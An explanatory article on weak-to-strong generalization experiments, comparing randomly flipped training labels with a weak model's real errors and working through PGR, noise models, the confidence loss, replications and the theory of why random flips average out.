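# Random label noise and real weak-model errors in tests of weak-to-strong generalization

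## How the tests work and how wrong labels are made

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model learns from a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than those answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI coined the name in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Developers steer language models largely by training them on human judgments of good and bad answers, which works as long as people can judge the answers. It may stop working once a model writes, for example, a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. To study this problem in advance, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the more capable system being supervised.

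In these tests, a large model trains on labels that contain mistakes. In some experiments a real small model supplies the labels. In others the experimenter starts from correct labels and flips a share of them at random, which is simpler to do and much simpler to analyse. A strong model that learns well when a random 30% of its labels are wrong may not learn as well when a weak model got 30% wrong. Burns and colleagues found that label sets of equal accuracy led to very different gains, and Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for linear learners that a supervisor's own error does not determine how large the student's error will be.

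### The standard experiment

The experiment needs a task with known answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The answer attached to a training example is its label. Burns and colleagues proceed as follows on their language tasks:

1. They split the examples into two halves and train a small model on the first half with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor predicts the answers for the second half. Its predictions, right or wrong, become the training labels.
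3. A larger model, the student, trains on the second half with those labels. It has no access to the correct ones.
4. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could reach with perfect supervision.
5. All three models take the same test, which the researchers mark against the correct answers.

The split matters because a model can memorise answers it has already seen, so labels from the supervisor's own training half would overstate its ability. For the same reason, the researchers keep related examples, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half.

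They ran this on 22 language datasets, each converted to a yes-or-no task with balanced classes, so guessing scores 50%. They also used chess puzzles and the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward model, the component that predicts which answer people prefer. Others have since used the recipe with openly available models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses Qwen-1.8B as the weak model and Qwen-14B as the strong one. Its weak accuracies range from 78.9% to 83.8%, and its ceilings from 89.7% to 93.4%.

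The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 80% and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only equals its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it falls below its supervisor.

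PGR is a ratio, so it should be read alongside the accuracies. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the old classifier AlexNet, with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for two stronger models. One student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9%. The more accurate student has the lower PGR, 0.42 against 0.58, because its ceiling was further above AlexNet's accuracy. The ratio is also unstable when the gap between weak accuracy and ceiling is small. If the weak accuracy is 88% and the ceiling is 90%, an error of one percentage point in the student's measured accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

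On the language tasks, GPT-4 with plain training on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On the reward-model data, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026), which reviews later work, describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels.

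The set-up's inventors point out that the errors of today's small models may differ from the errors people will make when they supervise stronger systems. A test with random flips is even further from the human case, because the flips stand in for a weak model's errors, which already stand in for a person's.

### Four ways to make wrong labels

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ its correct label, $\tilde{y}$ the label used in training, and $K$ the number of classes.

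**Symmetric noise.** Every label has the same probability $\eta$ of being wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, give the rule in a form equivalent to

$$P(\tilde{y}=k \mid y) = \begin{cases} 1-\eta & \text{if } k=y \\ \eta/(K-1) & \text{if } k\neq y \end{cases}$$

With two classes, random label noise flips each label with probability $\eta$. With ten classes and $\eta = 0.4$, each of the nine wrong classes has a probability of about 4.4%.

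**Class-conditional noise.** Here the probability depends on the true class. A transition matrix $T$ holds the probabilities, one row for each true class:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i)$$

Each row adds up to 1. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog, which is more likely to be labeled "cat" than "fish". Symmetric noise is the special case in which all entries off the diagonal are equal.

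A medical example has the same form. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), the experimenters turn positive findings into negative ones at a set rate and negative findings into positive ones at a quarter of that rate. At the 40% setting the matrix, with the positive class first, is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

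The "40%" is the share of wrong labels among images that show the finding. If one image in ten shows the finding and 10% of the other images are also mislabeled, the overall share of wrong labels is $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.13$, or 13%.

**Instance-dependent noise.** The probability now depends on the input itself, so that a blurred photograph can have a higher risk of a wrong label than a sharp one of the same class. Song and colleagues write it as

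$$\rho_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i,\, x)$$

When label noise depends on the input, each input can have its own matrix. The survey found that most methods for noisy labels assumed that the noise does not depend on the input. It attributed this to the difficulty of modelling input-dependent noise.

**Predictions of a trained model.** A classifier $f$ computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score:

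$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

A weak model's errors are an extreme case of instance-dependent noise. Once the model is trained, it gives the same label each time it is run on a given input, so the probability that the label is wrong is either 0 or 1. Similar inputs also tend to share their errors. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) describes a medical image model that errs on both of two radiographs if they contain the same ambiguous shadow.

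Ten invented film reviews show the difference. Five are positive and five negative, and each method has produced three wrong labels, in bold.

| Review | Correct | Symmetric | Class-conditional | Instance-dependent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wonderful from start to finish. | pos | pos | **neg** | pos | pos |
| 2. I loved the cast. | pos | **neg** | pos | pos | pos |
| 3. Not bad at all. | pos | pos | pos | **neg** | **neg** |
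| 4. The best film of the year. | pos | pos | **neg** | pos | pos |
| 5. A warm and moving story. | pos | pos | **neg** | **neg** | pos |
| 6. Dull and far too long. | neg | neg | neg | neg | neg |
| 7. I hated the ending. | neg | **pos** | neg | neg | neg |
| 8. Not good, not funny. | neg | neg | neg | neg | **pos** |
| 9. Great, another sequel nobody needed. | neg | neg | neg | **pos** | **pos** |
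| 10. The worst film of the year. | neg | **pos** | neg | neg | neg |

The symmetric rule flips each review's label with probability 0.3. The class-conditional rule uses a probability of 0.5 for positive reviews and 0.1 for negative ones. The instance-dependent rule uses 0.65 for the three reviews with negation or sarcasm and 0.15 for the other seven. Each rule produces three errors on average, and its column is 70% accurate.

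The labels in the last column come from a simple model that has learned to classify reviews by single words. It counts "bad" against a film and "good" for it, regardless of the words before them. All three of its errors result from this method, and it would probably also mislabel a new review that reads "not bad for a sequel." If the random labels in the symmetric column were drawn again, the errors would fall on other reviews, and nothing in the text would help predict which ones.

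### Why researchers simulate noise

Song and colleagues cite shares of wrong labels between 8.0% and 38.5% in real-world datasets, but experimenters can't adjust the share in a given dataset to see what changes. Gu and colleagues give this as the reason why most research relies on simulation. Random flipping lets experimenters choose any rate, and it needs only a dataset with correct labels and a few lines of code. Flips at 40%, both symmetric and between similar classes, are still used as benchmarks. *DELTA* (2025), for example, tests on them alongside images with real annotation errors.

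Theorists have also proved more about flips than about other kinds of noise. *SIMIT* (2026) credits Natarajan and colleagues (2013) with showing that noise independent of the input leaves the best classifier unchanged, even at substantial rates. Experimenters who use flips therefore know roughly what to expect.

Random label flips are less realistic than the errors labellers make. To imitate human annotators, Gu and colleagues trained several "rater" models on one part of the data with correct labels, then had them label the rest. The weak-to-strong procedure starts with the same steps. They compared the model-made labels with labels people had given to the same pictures. People had erred on only about 4.8% of the pictures, so the researchers first raised the share of human errors to match. On a scale where 0 means identical label distributions and 1 means no overlap, the model-made labels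 in the low-noise set were 0.180 from the human ones, compared with 0.196 for class-conditional flips and 0.207 for symmetric flips. The order was the same at all three noise levels they tried, but the margins were small, and most of the distance to human labelling remained.

### Hard and soft labels

Labels can be hard (a single class) or soft (a probability for each class). If the word-counting model gives "Not bad at all" a 45% chance of being positive, the hard label is "negative" and the soft label is 45% positive and 55% negative.

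The difference enters through the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For two classes the usual choice is cross-entropy,

$$-\big[\,p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the label and $q$ the student's probability for "positive". This is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. A hard "negative" label, with $p = 0$, pushes the student towards complete certainty in a wrong answer. The soft label pulls it only to 0.45, so a doubtful mistake does less harm than a confident one. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, likewise conclude from a theoretical model with several labels per input that a supervisor's raw scores are worth using when they are available.

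Burns and colleagues used soft labels, which give class probabilities, in their main language experiments. A flipped label is a single class with no probability attached. Comparing soft model labels with hard flipped ones would mix two differences, where the errors fall and whether the labels include information about confidence. A matched comparison therefore uses hard labels on both sides, and its result may not hold for students trained on soft labels.

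### Matching the accuracy

In a comparison at matched accuracy, the label sets have the same share of wrong labels and differ only in which labels are wrong. For a comparison on SciQ, a set of science questions, Burns and colleagues trained simple weak classifiers on 10,000 examples and used them to assign hard labels to another 13,000. They made a second set by flipping correct labels at random until the accuracy was the same. Gu and colleagues paired each of their model-labelled datasets with a randomly flipped one in the same way, and Xu and colleagues did so for medical images. Randomly flipped labels have no supervisor to test, so the PGR formula uses the share of correct labels in place of the weak accuracy.

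Matching the error rate of random noise to that of a weak model takes some care. *Strength from Weakness* (2020), an early study with both kinds of label, trained a network to 90% accuracy on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10 and compared it with random noise. To make the noise, the study kept each correct label with probability 0.9 and otherwise drew a new one at random from all ten classes, including the original. One redraw in ten restores the correct label, so 9% of labels are wrong instead of 10%. Chance also shifts the error rate, but only slightly in large sets. At a flip rate of 30%, the share of errors among 13,000 labels has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points.

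Tests being compared must also use the same number of labels. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 labels from a weak model stayed close to that model's accuracy, while one trained on 2,000 labels from the same model surpassed it.

Random flips can match a weak model's overall accuracy but spread the errors differently across classes. A weak model may make most of its errors on positive reviews, while symmetric flips affect both classes equally. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) partly corrects this for image data by training a classifier, recording how often it confuses each pair of classes, and weighting the random flips accordingly at a chosen overall rate. Gu and colleagues use the measured confusion rates directly as the matrix $T$. Such flips reproduce, on average, how often the model mistakes one class for another,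 but not which examples within a class it gets wrong.

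## Equal accuracy, different errors: the language-model comparison

In a language-model comparison published in December 2023, Burns and colleagues prepared six sets of training labels for each dataset, all with the same share of errors, and trained strong students on each set. The sets differed mainly in which labels were wrong.

### Six label sets

One of the six sets of labels consists of the weak supervisor's own predictions. To make each of the other five, the researchers started from correct labels and flipped as many as the weak supervisor had got wrong.

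| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What the errors imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model got wrong | Limited ability |
| Random | A random selection | Pure noise |
| Longest prompt | The longest examples, by number of characters | A bias that is easy to learn |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest examples | A bias that is easy to learn |
| Strong model unconfident | Those on which the strong ceiling model is least confident | Mistakes on hard questions |
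| Strong model confidently correct | Those the strong ceiling model gets right with the most confidence | Mistakes chosen to mislead the student |

The researchers name four kinds of error they had in mind: pure noise, easy-to-model bias, hard-to-model bias and adversarial bias. They don't state which set represents which kind, so the last column is partly an interpretation.

With three errors among the ten film reviews of the previous section, the longest-prompt rule would flip the labels of reviews 1, 9 and 10, while the shortest-prompt rule would flip those of reviews 2, 3 and 7. Both rules are artificial, but a code reviewer who loses track in long programs would make errors similar to those of the longest-prompt rule.

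The longest-prompt rule gives every long example a wrong label, so nothing in the training data contradicts the pattern "on long inputs, give the opposite answer". If 30% of the labels are wrong, a student that learns this pattern perfectly scores 70% on the test, the same accuracy as its labels, and its PGR is 0. If the 30% are random flips, about 70% of the long examples still have correct labels, which contradict the pattern.

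The effect of the two confidence-based sets is harder to predict. If the wrong labels are on the examples that are easiest for a strong model, they conflict with what it could readily learn, so a student might not learn them. But those examples may also share features, and the student could then learn to answer all of them wrongly.

Burns and colleagues found that PGR could "vary wildly" with the structure of the errors, which also affected how well their training methods worked. They charted the results for individual datasets, and their text gives no average PGR for any of the six sets. They single out random noise as a kind of error from which students generalise well.

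The theory for linear learners allows for such differences. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' errors.

The comparison probably mixes soft and hard labels, because the researchers produced the weak supervisor's labels in the same way as in their main experiments. The gap between the weak-supervisor and random sets may therefore not be due only to where the errors fall. This problem doesn't affect comparisons among the five flipped sets.

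### Accuracy during training

Burns and colleagues also tracked the agreement between students and labels during training on three of the datasets. With a weak model's labels, the student often improved for a while and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. It learned longest-prompt errors much faster. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training because it learned the correct labels without learning the errors.

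The researchers call the later phase overfitting to the weak labels. The student learns regularities in the supervisor's mistakes and repeats them on new inputs. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, and it can happen before the student has seen any example twice. On the data for ChatGPT's reward model, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then declined well before the end of a single pass. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose until the end.

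More data does not prevent this kind of overfitting. With unlimited examples, a student that simply fits its labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which additional teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher. Too few labels are also a problem, as the simulation with 75 and 2,000 labels showed, so an intermediate number can work best.

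To measure how much overfitting hurt the student, Burns and colleagues used early stopping, which keeps the version of the student that does best on an evaluation set during training. They first chose that version by its accuracy on correct labels, which they call "cheating" because a real supervisor of a stronger model would not have those labels. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the student at the end of training, and by 10 points over a student stopped according to weak labels. On the reward-model data, the gain was about 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to overestimate true performance. The gains are also in PGR, so if the ceiling's accuracy is 20 points above the supervisor's, a 15-point gain in PGR is a 3-point gain in accuracy.

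Random flips don't cause this difficulty with early stopping. Suppose each held-out label in a two-class task is wrong with probability $\eta$, regardless of the input, and the student's true accuracy is $s$. The student agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

$$s(1-\eta) + (1-s)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)s$$

For $\eta = 0.3$ this equals $0.3 + 0.4s$. If the student's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, its agreement with the flipped labels rises from 62% to 66%. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the most accurate version of the student also has the highest expected agreement, so an experimenter can identify it using a large enough held-out set with flipped labels. With a weak model's labels, agreement can keep rising as the student learns the weak model's errors, even while the student's accuracy falls. An experimenter who tests an early-stopping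 method only on random flips would miss this problem.

### How many errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. With plain training, this agreement was high in all three settings (language tasks, chess and reward modelling) and often clearly higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement can exceed that accuracy only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes.

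For a two-class task, the share of repeated mistakes follows from three accuracies and agreement rates. Let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $s$ the student's accuracy, $A$ their agreement and $c$ the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats. Inputs on which both are right count towards both $A$ and $s$. Among the supervisor's errors, the repeated ones count only towards $A$ and the corrected ones only towards $s$. Hence

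$$A - s = (1-w)c - (1-w)(1-c)$$

and therefore

$$c = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A-s}{2(1-w)}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 78%, and they agree on 84% of inputs. Then $c = 0.6$, so the student repeats 60% of the supervisor's errors even though it is 8 points more accurate.

When labels are flipped at random, a student's agreement with them on new inputs cannot exceed their accuracy, except by chance. Expected agreement, $\eta + (1-2\eta)s$, is highest at $s = 1$, where it equals $1-\eta$, the share of correct labels. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy is therefore a sign that the supervisor's errors are at least partly predictable from the input.

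Some repeated errors would occur without any copying, because some questions are hard for both models and a strong model trained on correct labels would also get some of them wrong. The value of $c$ is therefore an upper limit on copying. Estimating how much of $c$ comes from the weak labels would require checking how often the strong ceiling model makes the same mistakes.

Larger students consistently agreed less with the supervisor than smaller ones did, especially on inputs that the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues had expected the opposite, because more capacity should make imitation easier. Overall agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modelling. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data is limited. Part of the trend may also be due to larger models making fewer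 mistakes of their own.

### The confidence loss

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the weak label contradicts it. They call this the auxiliary confidence loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f(x)$ is the student's probability for "yes" and $f_w(x)$ is the weak label. $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own answer as a hard label, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold so that half of the examples in each training batch count as "yes", to match the balanced classes. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0, so the student at first learns mainly from the weak labels. It rises over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest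 students and 0.5 for the others.

Using this loss is equivalent to training on a mixed target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha\hat{f}_t(x)$. If a positive film review has the hard weak label "negative", or 0, and the student's probability for "positive" is above the threshold, the target is 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$, which favours neither answer, and 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.75$, which favours the student's answer. If the student's probability is below the threshold, its answer is also "negative" and the target is 0 for any $\alpha$, as in plain training, so the extra term can correct only mistakes the student does not share.

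With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, and on some datasets it had little effect or lowered accuracy. Its gains came mainly from reducing imitation of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, agreement with the supervisor fell below the student's accuracy, which by the formula above means the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. For students much larger than their supervisors, the benefit of using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training fell from 15 points of PGR to about 5, so there was less overfitting to avoid.

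Two approaches from work on random noise did not help in the same experiments. Generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed to be robust to wrong labels, did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. When the researchers added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the supervisor's answers less well, especially early in training, but their final performance did not improve. Adding noise does not remove the systematic errors already in the labels. These trials were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they don't rule out either approach.

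### Making the errors trivial to copy

The six label sets differ in where the errors fall, which affects both how easily a student can copy the errors and which inputs have them. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the weak model's labels and changed only how easy they were to copy. They ended each prompt with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same words with "incorrect", depending on the weak model's prediction. The student could then match its training labels by reading the last line, without considering the question.

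Almost all of the gain disappeared. The table gives average PGR across tasks.

| Training method | Original prompts | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The average of 0.046 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the confidence loss still clearly improved results on several tasks. The labels had the same errors on the same examples as before, so neither their accuracy nor the location of the errors can explain the drop. A simpler experiment by the same researchers, using linear classifiers on a language model's internal features, also produced little gain when the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly.

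The added sentence is an extreme case, since real tasks do not contain the supervisor's answer. The researchers chose it because future models may come closer to this situation. Models that learn from large amounts of human writing are likely to become good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes. The finding that larger students copy less may therefore not hold when people are the supervisors, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may make current results too optimistic.

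They are even more critical of random flips as a model of human supervision. They think it is trivial to choose error structures from which students generalise well, such as random noise, but that these are "very disanalogous" to supervising systems more capable than people, where the structure of human errors is what matters.

### Later models and missing comparisons

The students in these experiments came from the GPT-4 family of 2023, which OpenAI has not released for others to train. The research group EleutherAI has since repeated parts of the work with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on the original language datasets and a few others. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On four datasets all the models were nearly perfect, so there was no gap to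 recover. PGR was positive on each of the other 21.

EleutherAI had less success with the confidence loss. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in a one-sided paired t-test). This is consistent with the original experiments, where the loss had a large effect on other models but did little for those of roughly this size. *Getting started with AI alignment research* describes a smaller reproduction that found hardly any gain from plain training. GPT-2 scored 65.0%, and the larger GPT-2-medium scored 65.5% after training on GPT-2's labels. The ceiling was 69.9%, so the PGR is about 0.1.

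PGR is harder to interpret with newer models, because a student may outperform its supervisor before any training. In the question-answering experiments of *Trust Functions*, OLMo2-1B supervised OLMo2-13B. The supervisor scored 43.1%. The student scored 74.7% after training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. The usual formula gives a PGR of 0.83, but the student had scored 73.8% before training, so the weak labels added less than one point, while correct labels added 7.4. Qwen3-14B, trained on labels from Qwen3-0.6B, went from 79.4% to 86.0%, close to the 87.0% it reached with correct labels. The gain from real weak labels therefore varies greatly between model families, even on the same benchmarks.

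*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests random flips without weak-model labels for comparison. It reports how accurately three open models classify reviews as positive or negative after training with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped. The figures in brackets are PGR, calculated from these accuracies with the share of correct labels as the weak accuracy.

| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
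|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% (0.95) | 88.8% (0.88) | 75.5% (0.50) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% (0.74) | 81.6% (0.48) | 57.7% (−0.07) |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% (0.82) | 95.1% (1.04) | 85.1% (0.74) |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the models recovered most of the gap. At 40%, Qwen2-0.5B fell below the accuracy of its labels, so random flips do not guarantee a gain. The results also vary a good deal by chance, as Llama-2-7B did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with 20% or none.

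As of October 2026, a search of preprints and the web found no repetition of the six-set comparison with language models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the difference between random flips and weak-model errors at matched accuracy is unknown for current language models. The search also found no weak-to-strong test on language models that includes class-conditional flips. Such a test would show how much of the difference comes from confusing some classes more often than others, and how much comes from the particular examples that the weak model gets wrong.

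Evidence from related tasks mostly agrees with the 2023 results. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a benchmark for finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Real errors by experts, crowd workers and language models were considerably harder for students on this benchmark than simulated noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a similar result by Zhu and colleagues (2022) for BERT, an older language model, which handled synthetic label flips well but realistic, input-dependent errors much less well. In arithmetic, *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found that a model's own wrong answers did more harm than random ones at similar accuracy.

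The closest recent comparison at matched error rates uses medical images. Xu and colleagues trained students on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model for medical images and text, and on randomly flipped labels with the same overall share of errors. On two of their three benchmarks, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels did clearly worse than those trained on random flips, by 0.08 to 0.20 in AUC. On the third, a set of chest X-rays with 15 classes, they did better by 0.027 to 0.044.

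## Why random flips average out

Random flips are easy to overcome because they follow no pattern. If fewer than half the labels are flipped, most inputs of a given kind keep their correct label, and a student that learns what those inputs have in common learns the correct answer. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this model of noise and showed that a learner with enough examples can overcome it.

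### The signal shrinks but keeps its sign

Write the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\eta$ again be the flip probability. A true label $y$ becomes $-y$ with probability $\eta$ and otherwise stays the same, so the expected noisy label is

$$E[\tilde{y} \mid y] = (1-\eta)\,y - \eta\, y = (1-2\eta)\,y$$

The flip does not depend on the input, so the same factor applies to the expected label at any input $x$:

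$$E[\tilde{y} \mid x] = (1-2\eta)\,E[y \mid x]$$

The best decision at $x$ is $+1$ if the expected true label is above zero and $-1$ if it is below. When $\eta$ is less than one half, the factor $1-2\eta$ is positive, so the noisy labels lead to the same decision. When $\eta$ is one half, the factor is zero and the labels contain no information about the answer. When $\eta$ is above one half, the factor is negative, so the noisy labels lead to the opposite decision.

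Random flips do lower the student's confidence. At $\eta = 0.3$, an input that is certainly positive has a 70% chance of a positive label, so a student that fits the labels well gives "positive" a probability of 0.7. An accuracy test counts this as correct because it takes the more probable class as the student's answer. If answers were instead sampled from the student's probabilities, 30% would be wrong.

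The weaker signal also requires more data. The random error in an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the signal is $1-2\eta$ times as large, the random error has to shrink by the same factor, which takes roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples. This is 6.25 times as many at a flip rate of 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Angluin and Laird get the same factor by counting disagreements. Their learner considers a list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of inputs disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of $\eta + (1-2\eta)\,d$, by the same reasoning as for agreement in the previous section.

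In their example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers and will accept a rule that misclassifies up to 20% of travellers. If the training records are all correct, a perfect rule disagrees with none of them and a rule that misclassifies 20% of travellers disagrees with 20%. If a random 30% of the records are wrong, the perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them and the other rule with 38%. The perfect rule still disagrees least, but the official needs more records to be sure of an 8-point difference than of a 20-point one.

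The factor is only a rough guide when the comparison is with perfectly clean data. A learner with clean data can discard a rule after a single mistake, but with even a little noise this could discard the correct rule. The first few wrong labels may therefore have a larger effect than the formula predicts.

### Voting among similar inputs

Suppose a dataset consists of groups of 25 similar inputs, and all the inputs in a group share a true label. The experimenter flips each label with probability 0.3, and the student gives each group the label that most of its members have. The student is wrong about a group only if at least 13 of its 25 labels were flipped, which happens about 2% of the time, so it is about 98% accurate even though its training labels are only 70% accurate.

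The table gives the share of groups in which the vote goes wrong, for other group sizes and flip rates.

| Inputs per group | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 32% | 41% |
| 25 | 2% | 15% | 31% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

At a flip rate of 40%, it takes 101 inputs to do about as well as 25 inputs at 30%. This is the fourfold increase expected from the data factors, which are 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

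Now suppose a weak model labels the same inputs and gives every member of a group the same label, which is correct for 70% of the groups. The labels are again 70% accurate, but all 25 votes in a group agree, so the majority vote is wrong for 30% of the groups, however large the groups are. Voting can even increase the error rate. If the weak model mislabels 13 of the 25 inputs in some groups and none in the others, and 30% of all its labels are wrong, the majority vote is wrong for about 58% of the groups.

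A real weak model's errors are a function of the input, so similar inputs often share them, though rarely as neatly as in this example. Learning theory has studied the more extreme case of an adversary who chooses the errors to do the most harm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random at any fixed rate below one half, whereas with adversarial errors the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the learner's error rate.

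### When the two classes have different flip rates

Symmetric flips leave the best decision unchanged, but class-conditional flips can move it. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that $x$ is positive, $a$ the flip rate of positives and $b$ the flip rate of negatives. A noisy label is positive if a true positive kept its label or a true negative lost it, so

$$P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x) = (1-a)\,p(x) + b\,(1-p(x)) = (1-a-b)\,p(x) + b$$

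A student that fits these labels answers "positive" when this probability is above 0.5. Provided that $a+b$ is less than 1, this means

$$p(x) > \frac{0.5-b}{1-a-b}$$

If $a$ equals $b$, the right-hand side is 0.5. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, the rates from the chest X-ray example in the first section, the cut-off moves to 0.8. The student then answers "negative" for an image with a 75% chance of showing the finding.

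How much this matters depends on how many inputs are doubtful. If every input is clearly positive or clearly negative, $p(x)$ is always 1 or 0, and a cut-off of 0.8 gives the same answers as one of 0.5. For doubtful inputs, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, cite a result by Lugosi (1992) for a learner that has unlimited data but does not know the flip rates. Its error can be as high as the lowest achievable error multiplied by

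$$1 + \frac{2|a-b|}{1-2\max(a,b)}$$

For rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the multiplier is 4. The worst case is an input just below the new cut-off, where answering "negative" is wrong almost 80% of the time, compared with about 20% for "positive".

Once more than half of the positives are flipped, the student labels even clear positives "negative". With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, the cut-off is 1.33, which no probability can reach, so the student answers "negative" to everything. The class-conditional column in the earlier table of film reviews is a borderline case. Its flip rates of 0.5 and 0.1 give a cut-off of exactly 1, so an obviously positive review is equally likely to be labelled negative or positive.

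Overall accuracy can hide this failure. If the classes are balanced, flip rates of 0.6 for positives and 0.1 for negatives make the labels 65% accurate, and a student that always answers "negative" scores 50%. If only one input in ten is positive, the labels are 85% accurate and the same student scores 90%, so its PGR is positive even though it finds no positive cases.

### Correcting for known flip rates

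Even when the student misses every positive, the labels contain the information needed to find them. At flip rates of 0.6 and 0.1, a clear positive has a positive label 40% of the time and a clear negative only 10% of the time. A learner that knows the rates can use this difference. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives two ways to do so, both of which work as long as $a+b$ is below 1.

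One is to change the loss so that the noise cancels on average. If $\ell_+$ is the ordinary loss when the label is positive and $\ell_-$ the loss when it is negative, the corrected losses are

$$\tilde{\ell}_+ = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_+ - a\,\ell_-}{1-a-b}, \qquad \tilde{\ell}_- = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_- - b\,\ell_+}{1-a-b}$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, a positive label contributes $1.8\,\ell_+ - 0.8\,\ell_-$ and a negative label contributes $1.2\,\ell_- - 0.2\,\ell_+$. A true positive has a positive label 60% of the time and a negative one 40% of the time. Its expected loss is therefore

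$$0.6\,(1.8\,\ell_+ - 0.8\,\ell_-) + 0.4\,(1.2\,\ell_- - 0.2\,\ell_+) = \ell_+$$

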